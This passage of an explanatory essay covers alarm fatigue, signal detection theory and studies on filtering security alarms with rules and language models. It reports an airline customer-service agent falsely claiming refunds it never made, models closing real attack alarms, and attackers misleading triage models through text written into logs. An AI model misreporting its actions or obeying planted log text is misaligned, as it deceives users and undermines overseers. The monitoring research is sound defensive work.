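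Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that the decline shrank or disappeared when observers took a half-hour break, received a telephone call during the watch or were told how well they were doing. Urging them to pay special attention made no difference, which suggests that the problem was not simply a lack of effort.

### Ability and willingness

An observer can miss a signal because it looks like everything else, or because it looks slightly unusual but not unusual enough to report. Psychologists began applying signal detection theory to Mackworth's finding in the early 1960s. The theory measures these two causes separately.

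The theory assumes that every event gives the observer an impression of some strength. The impressions from harmless events and from signals each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, d′. The observer says "yes" when an impression is stronger than a criterion c, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Then

share of signals reported = Φ(d′/2 − c)

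share of harmless events reported = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A stricter criterion, like a higher radar threshold, reduces both correct reports and false ones. A fall in sensitivity, with the criterion unchanged, reduces correct reports but increases false ones.

An observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should use a stricter criterion when signals are rare. If b is the share of events that are signals, the best criterion is

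c = ln((1 − b) / b) / d′

For an observer with a sensitivity of 2, this gives:

| Share of events that are signals | Best criterion | Signals found | Harmless events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The observer is equally good at telling signals from harmless events in every row, but misses 16% of signals in the first and 90% in the last. This strategy makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best criterion when 1% of events are signals would be zero again. But a reviewer who sees every wasted investigation, and rarely learns of a miss, may not give misses that much weight.

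Psychologists still disagree about whether observers on a long watch lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, or both. Klein and Feltmate describe a review of studies up to the mid-1970s that found a stricter criterion in almost all of them and a loss of sensitivity in only some. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Daydreaming complicates the question because observers who aren't looking make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, which can appear in the formulas as a change in criterion, sensitivity or both, even if neither has changed.

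### When targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested how rarity affects people's ability to find targets in images somewhat like those from an airport baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found much the same. Volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The researchers warned them that tools would be rare and told them not to answer "absent" automatically. The first three columns below give the results for ten volunteers, and the last two apply the formulas above to those average rates.

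| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, so the extra misses came from a greater reluctance to say "present". Another ten volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed only 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Many had apparently noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key out of habit. The formulas cannot distinguish such slips from a strict standard of evidence.

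That result does not apply to every search. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that the chance to correct an answer helped only marginally in later experiments with harder searches. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to attention drifting from the task.

The best summary of the evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes 62 comparisons. When targets were rare, people used a stricter criterion for reporting one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The shift in criterion was similar for novices and professionals.

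People also adjust to how common each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs in which people searched for illegal items in a game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Seeing many genuine password leaks among AI alarms may therefore do little to prepare a reviewer for a much rarer kind of attack.

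### Security analysts and false alarms

In most systems that detect computer intrusions, more than 90% of alarms are false, and in some 99% are, according to research cited in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). In the experiment, 52 people, recruited mainly through a university, acted as junior analysts. Each alarm showed one user logging in from two distant cities within a short time, and the participants decided whether to pass it to a senior analyst. One group received 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other received seven real and 43 false.

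| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Real alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in real alarms found was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of no effect, because each participant in the second group had only seven real alarms, so a single miss lowered their score by 14 percentage points.

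The lower base rate of real alarms accounts for most of the fall from 80% to 33%. If the second group had judged each alarm as well as the first, only about 39% of the alarms it passed on would have been real. The extra time per alarm is more informative. The second group spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm, compared with 15.6 for the first, so it would get through about a quarter fewer alarms in a fixed shift.

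Some participants became more cautious because real alarms were rare. One in the second group escalated many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) add in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* that false alarms may even help analysts by showing them what normal activity looks like, though this claim is based partly on personal experience.

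### People who approve an AI agent's actions

A coding agent that asks permission before running a command is in effect raising an alarm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since the commands are nearly always harmless.

To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of the requests contained enough information to show the danger.

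The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster than the others from the start. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most requests with its automated check. Even so, missing 86% of commands that were meant to be obvious is a very high rate.

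People still check some of what AI agents do. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

Fatigue is harder to tell from justified trust outside experiments. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the researchers did not measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more and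 had less to comment on.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effects clear, so even an alert reviewer might have approved it.

### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem?

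The decline in detection over time that Mackworth measured probably overstates the problem for people who review alarms. His signal was brief, so an observer who looked away missed it, whereas an alarm stays in the queue until someone closes it. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection does not decline over time when signals stay visible. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, in which performance fell little or not at all over several hours, although observers missed many signals throughout.

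The effect of rarity is harder to dismiss, because it appears even when the image stays on the screen until the person answers. Its size is less certain. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was much larger when people were told after every answer whether they were right, and few reviewers at work get feedback that quickly. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may mean that researchers were more likely to publish striking results.

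Evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the cases. The specialists may also have behaved differently because one setting was a real clinic. Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity, and point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so they are less likely to press a key too hastily.

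Laboratory studies may also understate the problem. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed put targets in 2% to 5% of images, but at the security centre that Yang and colleagues studied, only 0.01% of alerts were true attacks. Larger differences in target frequency produced larger shifts in participants' criterion for reporting a target, but very few studies have tested frequencies as low as 0.01%.

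### How removing false alarms can raise detection

Asking reviewers to try harder probably won't solve the problem, since neither Mackworth's urging nor Fleck and Mitroff's warning did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. A filter also raises the share of real alarms in the queue, but it does so by removing harmless alarms instead of adding real ones.

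*SAIBERSOC* (2020) tested this directly at a university's working security centre. Sixty-three small groups of students, mostly pairs, spent 50 minutes looking for attacks in recorded network traffic. The researchers had inserted two attacks into it. About half the groups used the detection software's default rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules, mostly ones that reported policy violations the university didn't care about, such as the use of chat programs. Neither attack triggered any of those rules, so switching them off removed no alerts about the attacks.

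With the shorter list, 71% of groups reported at least one attack, compared with 57% with the default rules, but this difference could be due to chance. Groups with the shorter list had about three times the odds of reporting the attack that produced only one high-priority alert. There was no significant difference for the other attack, which set off many alerts. We would expect this pattern if false alarms mainly hide threats that produce few alerts.

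In groups with the shorter list, reports of the inserted attacks rose from 19 to 29, while other reports rose only from 54 to 60. The participants were students who knew that at least one attack was coming, so working analysts might benefit more or less from a shorter list. The researchers also chose rules that could not hide either attack, and a company cannot guarantee this for real attacks.

The number of harmless events matters as well as their share. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews several experiments in which people detected fewer signals when events came faster, even though the share of signals stayed the same. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending more actions for review can make an AI agent less safe. The paper assumes this fatigue and does not measure it in people.

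A filter that loses some real alarms can therefore improve detection even when reviewers already have time for the whole queue. If it removes a share x of the real alarms, and reviewers recognise a share h₁ of real alarms before filtering and h₂ afterwards, detection improves when

(1 − x) × h₂ > h₁

In Fleck and Mitroff's first group, people found 69% of tools when 2% of displays contained one and 81% when 10% did. To raise the share of real alarms from 2% to 10%, a filter would have to remove more than four in five harmless alarms. If reviewers behaved like the people in that group, the filter could also remove up to about 15% of real alarms before reviewers found fewer in total. But if that 15% included every attack of one kind, reviewers would never see that kind, even though the total they found had not fallen.

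## Can software close harmless alarms without closing real ones?

A filter can help reviewers even if it closes a few real alarms, so a company considering one needs to know how many it would close. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measures this in unusual detail. For the paper, Jérémy Canale built a simulated company, attacked it, and followed each attack from the logs through the detectors to the reviewers' queue.

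### A company with 26 kinds of attack

Canale modelled the company on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 computers, 23 services running on 166 machines, and 35 kinds of log that record about 415,000 events a day. The simulator labels every event that belongs to an attack, so researchers can count how many attack events each stage loses.

Some attacks misuse a person's account, for example by connecting from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later. In others, a service reads 10 to 30 times its usual amount of data, or a program opens password files it has no reason to touch. Many of the 26 attack types resemble harmless activity. Taking emergency access counts as an attack when nothing has gone wrong, but engineers also do it to fix outages. A surge of data between two sites may be a theft or the nightly backup. The simulator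 labels these benign anomalies too, so most false alarms can be traced to a cause.

Canale assumed that reviewers could tolerate ten false alarms a day, and measured the share of attacks that each detector found within that limit. A set of 29 fixed rules found 73% of the attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but found none within the limit.

The better detectors added up weak signals about the same person, device or service. Each signal raises a risk score r:

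new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight w of about 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. Two different signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from zero to 0.75, above the alarm threshold of 0.7. A milder discount for frequent rules produced 290 false alarms a day. This discount produced 30 and still found 62% of the attacks, or 49% within the budget.

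The discount can mask real attacks, as an adaptive radar threshold can mask real targets. When employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the signal for a never-before-seen program became common, so it lost most of its weight. The detector's recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

### Exceptions learned from harmless activity

Security teams often quieten a noisy rule by adding exceptions, which suppress its alarms for a particular person, device or service. Canale automated this with software that recorded which rules fired on whose harmless activity for the first 12 hours, then suppressed those combinations. False alarms fell from 4,310 a day to 62, while recall fell from 69% to 60%.

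This favorable trade-off depends on which attacks are in the test. Canale finalized the rules and the method for learning exceptions knowing 16 of the attack types, and wrote the other ten afterwards. The rules with exceptions found 85% of attacks of the first 16 types and 22% of attacks of the later ten. The best detector, which also spreads risk between linked people, devices and services, found 97% and 30%.

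The exceptions probably caused less than half of this drop. Even if every attack they hid was of a later type, the overall figures imply that the rules without exceptions would have found at most about 44% of the later attacks. The rest of the drop must come from the rules, which Canale wrote before those attacks existed, or from the attacks being harder to detect.

Three of the later types were bulk thefts or transfers that showed up only as an unusual volume in one log, and every detector with a tolerable number of false alarms missed them. Canale added a comparison with the same hour on earlier days only after these misses were known. The comparison found 29 of 39 such cases without adding false alarms. A version that ignored the time of day raised false alarms during the nightly backup and missed 12 of 14 surges between sites.

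### Language models as the first reviewer

Next, Canale had a language model review every alarm from the detector that added up weak signals. The model saw up to 25 of the events behind each alarm, along with facts such as the employee's role and usual hours. If it judged the activity benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alarm. The test covered two simulated days and 73 attacks, of which the detector had found 39.

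| Who closes alarms | False alarms a day | Attacks still in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 |
| Gemini 4, with rare severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 4, with tools to search the logs | 9.3 | 30 |

Both Google models closed about 90% of the false alarms when they were used on every alarm. Flash-lite, the smaller model, also closed every alarm about 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 did the same for 12 (31%). Even reviewers who made no mistakes could have found at most 27 of the 39 attacks from the alarms Gemini 4 left open.

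None of the models' answers cited an event that was missing from the alarm. When Canale ran flash-lite again, it gave each of the 169 alarms the same verdict as before, so a second run would not have caught its misjudgements. In other experiments in the study, attackers could sometimes mislead the models by writing text into the logs.

### Training a small model to close alarms

A company could instead train its own model on past alarms. Canale tried this with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, leaving the ten later attack types out of the training data. Canale first trained the model to copy correct answers, then trained some versions further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it produces good answers.

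| Training | Familiar attack alarms closed | Unseen attack alarms closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the correct answers | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

All six runs of reinforcement learning made the model close more real alarms, especially of unseen types. The reward offers a possible explanation. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending it to a reviewer. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned half a point for sending one to a reviewer. If an alarm is real with probability p, then on average

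closing earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to review earns 0.5p

Closing therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4. In effect, the reward penalized a missed attack only one and a half times as much as a needless review.

This explanation remains a hypothesis. When Canale made the penalty for closing an attack five times as large, the share of alarms from unseen attack types that the model closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. This test was also narrow, since 56 of its 83 alarms concerned emergency access without an incident. In a separate run with every attack type in the training data, reinforcement learning cut wrongly closed alarms from 27% to 16%.

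### Deciding in advance what the model may close

Canale's final design restricts which alarms the model can close. Rare, severe signals go straight to reviewers, as does any alarm with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model processes the rest, and may close an alarm only if it classifies the activity as benign with a confidence of at least 0.9. The design also uses the better detector, which links people, devices and services.

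| Test | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks that depended on the model | Attacks it erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulations, no model | 61% | 17.8 | none | none |
| The same three, with Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 25 | 0 |
| Three fresh simulations, with Gemini 4 | 57% | 5.8 | 23 | 4 |

In the first three simulations, the detector found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those 127 would have reached reviewers whatever Gemini 4 answered. Gemini 4 closed 109 alarms that showed part of an attack, but this hid no attack from reviewers, because each had raised another alarm on a linked account or machine.

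The perfect score was partly luck. Only 25 attacks depended on the model, and a model that erased 11% of such attacks would still have about a one in twenty chance of erasing none of the 25. Over all six simulations, Gemini 4 erased four of the 48 attacks that depended on it.

Much of the improvement came from the detector. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks behind the simpler detector and 67% behind the better one, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. The rule about confidence kept four more attacks over three simulations and added 2.5 false alarms a day. It had no effect on the small trained models, which output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. One of them, trained with a single pass, closed 15 of the 25 attacks that reached it.

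Limits on the model cannot help catch an attack that never raises an alarm. In the first three simulations, the complete system found 113 of 128 attacks of the types used in tuning (88%), but only 14 of 81 attacks of the later types (17%).

### Results on a real log

Canale also ran several detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a friendly team had staged intrusions. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, only one combination of detectors found any of the intruders' activity, with a single correct alarm that covered 19 of the 169 intrusion events in the test. The intruders' logins looked like the many harmless cases of someone using a machine for the first time, and one detector flagged 32,000 such first uses a day. The laboratory's data came from a single kind of log, so the detectors had no second source to check against.

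The simulated company, by contrast, logs everything and keeps complete records of who owns each device. One person designed the attacks, their harmless lookalikes and the detectors. In the tests with language models, the company faced about 49 attacks a day, an unrealistically high number for 200 employees, and more than half of the alarms that reached the models were real. In another test, one detector's recall within the budget fell from 62% to 32% when the company grew tenfold.

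These conditions mostly favour the detectors, so their failures are stronger evidence than their successes. The language models' failures are harder to interpret, because a simulation may leave out clues that would help a model recognise a real attack.

### Treating an empty search as an all-clear

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, look for its own evidence. They replayed four days of recorded activity on a test network, including a staged attack, and selected 1,247 alarms, 225 of which came from the attack. The model received one alarm at a time and could search the logs before deciding whether to close it.

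The researchers tried five common ways of organising the model's work, and each missed at least 40% of the attack alarms. The simplest, a single pass with up to three searches, did best. Asking the model to check its own decision made the results worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Many misses followed searches that found nothing. With one method, the model closed 99% of the attack alarms when its searches returned no records, compared with 30% when at least one did. An empty search may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place. The problem is hard to notice because closing an alarm after an empty search is usually correct. Across the five methods, 937 such closures were correct and 211 were wrong.

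Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA closes an alarm only if it has found evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It missed seven of the 225 attack alarms (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alarms to analysts, or about 230, of which only about a dozen were false.

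The first agent's method of investigation seems to have prevented more misses than the debate did. The deciding agent overruled the first agent 31 times, each time closing a harmless alarm that the first would have escalated. In a smaller test, the first agent working alone found 50 of 54 attack alarms, the same number as all three agents together.

The test was also easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors had raised 220 of the 225 attack alarms and none of the harmless ones. A filter that forwarded only those two rules' alarms would have missed five attack alarms, two fewer than AIDA, with no false alarms. But choosing those rules would have required knowing in advance which alarms came from the attack, and the same filter might fail completely against a different one. In a second recording of 337 alarms, AIDA missed only one of about 20 attack alarms.

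### A test that supplied the evidence

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) reported much higher scores in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. They gave each model an alarm and a file of the network traffic around it, and asked whether the alarm was real. On a first set of 100 alarms, half of them real, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98% right, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 75%. On a second set of 35, the same models got 97%, 89% and 51%.

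The second set contained only five real attacks, and every model found four of them, which is too few to tell which model misses the fewest. GPT-5's record on harmless alarms is more impressive, since it dismissed all 80 in the two sets, but 80 is still a small sample. A model that wrongly kept 3.7% of harmless alarms would have about a one in twenty chance of dismissing all 80. At a security centre with 24,000 alarms a day, that model would pass on nearly 900 harmless ones daily.

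The models also had an advantage because someone had already chosen the right traffic for them. In the first set, harmless and malicious traffic came from separate recordings, so the rest of the file may have helped the models tell them apart.

### Agents that wrongly report success

Sometimes the misleading evidence comes from the monitored AI agent itself. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that tells a passenger it has refunded $686 when the database has no record of a refund. Of 9,876 simulated conversations, 616 ended with a false claim of this kind.

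Advani trained a small classifier on the words and pairs of words in the conversations. It found 51% of the false claims when it flagged 5% of the conversations for review, 72% when it flagged 10%, and 89% when it flagged 20%. At 10%, half of its flags were wrong. Language models that read the conversations did worse, apparently because they classified an agent's claims as true when it sounded confident.

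The study reports that the best language model found only 13% of the false claims at the same 10% flag rate, but comparing this with the classifier's result is unfair because false claims were much more common in the language model's test. The published recall and precision imply that they made up about 45% of that test and 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations in the language model's test would have found only 22% of the false claims. AUROC does not depend on how common false claims are, because it measures only how well a detector ranks them above other cases. It was 0.83 for the classifier on new tasks and at most 0.65 for the language models, so the classifier was still clearly better.

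Advani's detector was much less reliable in a new setting. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the other way round, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. Its flags would also be far less accurate if false claims were rarer. If one in 1,000 conversations contained a false claim, only about one flag in 75 would be right. Advani recommends the detector for triage and warns against relying on it without human review.

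### Why the results differ

| Study | System | Threats lost | Harmless cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale | Gemini 4, free to close any alarm | 31% | 90% |
| Canale | Gemini 4 with limits, first three simulations | 0% | 67% |
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, best of five methods | 40% | over 99% |
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1 in AIDA | 3% | 99% |
| Jajodia and colleagues | GPT-5 | 5% | 100% |
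| Advani | Word classifier, 10% flagged | 28% | 95% |

The table can't be used to rank the models because they were tested on different attacks. Gemini 4 is newer than GPT-5 but lost a much larger share of attacks in its first test, probably because that test was harder. Many of the attacks on the simulated company used ordinary tools at the wrong time or for the wrong purpose, and the company's harmless work included close copies of them. The traffic floods and password-guessing attacks in Jajodia and colleagues' files look much less like normal use. Missing evidence explains only part of the gap, since tools for searching the logs saved just three of the 12 attacks that Gemini 4 had erased.

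The studies also count misses differently. Tsegai and colleagues count each missed alarm. The best of their five methods missed 40 of the 126 alarms from a single website scan, but an analyst who received the other 86 would almost certainly have noticed the scan. Canale counts an attack as lost only when every alarm about it is gone. GPT-4.1's results would look better by that measure, except for the rare steps that raise only one or two alarms.

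Finally, the systems differed in how much they relied on past examples. The detectors in the simulated company and Advani's classifier had both learned from or been tuned on particular cases, and both did much worse on new ones. AIDA's instructions describe what counts as enough evidence to close an alarm, and they worked nearly as well on the second recording. But both recordings came from the same family of test networks, so AIDA has not yet been tested on the records of a working company.

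## Which safeguards keep a filter from hiding threats?

A company that lets software close alarms should expect it to close some that signal real threats. Radar engineers never built a perfect filter either, so they looked for ways to limit the harm from an imperfect one. Most of their methods have a counterpart in AI monitoring, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Filter only where the clutter is heavy

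In the 1940s the Radiation Laboratory tested a radio link that sent radar pictures from one ground station to another. The radar had one beam for high aircraft and another for distant, low ones. Clutter was worst at short range, so for the first 30 to 50 miles the link sent the upper beam's echoes after a moving-target filter had processed them. Beyond that it sent unfiltered echoes from the lower beam. A second channel carried the upper beam's unfiltered echoes, so the receiving station could see what the filter had removed.

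An aircraft approaching at a blind speed would therefore stay visible on the radar until it came within about 50 miles. By then, the crew would know its course and could work out where to look. The arrangement needed more equipment, including a second transmitter, and the radar still had blind speeds at short range, where a crew has the least time to react.

In AI monitoring, much of the new clutter comes from AI agents. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine security risks. These are a vendor's figures, and a "genuine risk" need not be an attack. Even so, a rule that closed every AI-related alert would hide 58 genuine risks in every 1,000 alerts.

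A narrower rule works better when most harmless alerts share one source. Suppose 600 of the 941 harmless alerts come from an add-on that decrypts browser data on developers' computers, and only two of the 58 genuine risks look the same. A rule limited to that add-on, that action and those computers would remove nearly two thirds of the harmless alerts and hide two risks. Canale's limits on which alarms a language model may close apply the same principle to triage. Someone has to identify the source first, though, and reviewers still have to check the other 341 harmless alerts.

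### Use filters with different blind spots

A moving-target filter's blind speeds depend on the pulse rate, so a radar that alternates between two rates can fill most of the gaps. At a wavelength of 9.2 cm, the first blind speed is just under 207 mph at 2,000 pulses a second and about 165 mph at 1,600. The two rates share no blind speed below about 827 mph, which is four times the first figure and five times the second. The filter's formula gives these responses, as a share of the maximum amplitude:

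| Radial speed | 2,000 pulses a second | 1,600 pulses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 165 mph | 59% | 0 |
| 207 mph | 0 | 71% |
| 331 mph | 95% | 0 |
| 413 mph | 0 | 100% |
| 827 mph | 0 | 0 |

A 1940s set would have needed a second delay of 625 microseconds in addition to its 500-microsecond one. The radar also has to split the time its beam spends on a target between the two rates, which leaves fewer pulses for each filter. If the interval changes after every pulse, second-sweep echoes from distant hills jump in range and no longer cancel. Sending a group of pulses at one rate and then a group at the other avoids this.

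An aircraft crossing a radar beam at a right angle produces no Doppler shift, so the radar needs a test that does not depend on motion to detect it. One approach from the 1970s compares echoes that have no Doppler shift with a regularly updated map of ground clutter, so the radar can detect the aircraft if its echo is strong enough.

Two AI monitors likewise help each other only if they miss different threats. Suppose each misses 20% of threats, and reviewers look at a session if either monitor raises an alarm. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both monitors miss the same threats, the pair still misses 20%. Between these extremes,

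share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

where m is each monitor's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. In the example, about 10% of threats would get past both monitors if their errors had the average correlation, compared with about 7% for the least correlated pair and 14% for the most correlated. It is therefore worth measuring the correlation before choosing a pair.

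Adding more models helped surprisingly little, because the nine gave only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding similar models could never raise that figure above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels whose errors remain positively correlated. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the errors are debatable. But item difficulty explained only about 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's 72% accuracy and the roughly 94% expected from independent models.

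*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results from a test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

That last figure is a reason to review a session when any monitor raises an alarm, instead of taking a vote, although this produces more false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 0.1% of a million harmless sessions a day, reviewers could get up to 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Requiring both monitors to agree would cut that number, but if their misses were independent, the pair would miss 36% of the threats.

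Using models from different developers should help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer. It also found stronger correlation among more accurate models, so two excellent monitors may share more of their remaining mistakes than two mediocre ones. Giving the second monitor different records, such as payments, will probably help more than changing developers.

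A company normally needs cases with known answers to measure how much two monitors' errors overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a method that partly avoids this need. Contradictory answers cannot all be right, so contradictions can give a minimum for the errors that models share. However, if two monitors consistently treat the same kind of attack as normal, they don't contradict each other, and the check misses the problem.

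### Check a sample of the closed alarms

Radar engineers left a faint residue of cancelled clutter on the screen to show that the radar was still sensitive there. A company can do a similar check by having people review a random sample of the alarms that its rules and models have closed.

If a share p of the closed alarms are real threats, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that an empty sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

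p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers check a sample of 3,000 closed alarms and find no threats, the upper limit on the share that are threats is about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 threats in a million closed alarms. To reduce the limit to ten in a million, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 alarms and find no threats.

If the million closed alarms contain ten threats, a sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including one. Such a sample can expose a badly written rule that hides one threat in every 500 alarms, but it will usually miss the few threats that a good rule hides.

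In the experiment on false alarms among junior analysts, the group with fewer real alarms spent about 21 seconds on each alarm. At that pace, one person would need nearly 18 hours to review 3,000 alarms. Reviewing 300,000 would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work, and a careful audit would take longer.

The formula is also valid only if reviewers recognise every threat they see. If they recognise only a share h, the limit rises to 3 / (n × h). Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers found 69% of the tools when tools were rarest. At that rate, the limit for 3,000 alarms would be about 0.14%, and threats are probably much rarer than that among closed alarms. Mixing the sample into the ordinary queue may help, because reviewers then do not know that a filter has already classified these alarms as harmless.

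A single random sample would include few alarms from the smaller rules. A rule that closed 5,000 of the million alarms would contribute only about 15 to a sample of 3,000. The company could instead take 300 from each of ten rules, which would put an upper bound of about 1% on each rule's threat rate. The guarantee for the million as a whole would be weaker if a few rules closed most of the alarms, but reviewers would have a better chance of finding one bad rule, which is more useful against an opponent who can choose where to hide.

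### Insert known threats

Random samples contain few threats, so a company that wants to measure recall has to add test threats, as radar engineers did with their friendly bomber. Airports do this during ordinary screening with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener notices the threat, then tells them it was fictional.

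Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that US officials hoped threat image projection would make screeners more diligent. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that real threats are so rare that, without this method, screeners would get little feedback on how well they detect them.

Measuring recall by inserting threats takes much less work than random sampling. If a pipeline catches all of 60 inserted attacks, its miss rate for similar attacks is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. But the company has to insert the attacks at the start of the pipeline, by staging the activity, so that they pass through the detectors and suppression rules. An attack placed directly in the review queue tests only the reviewers, just as TIP tests only the screeners.

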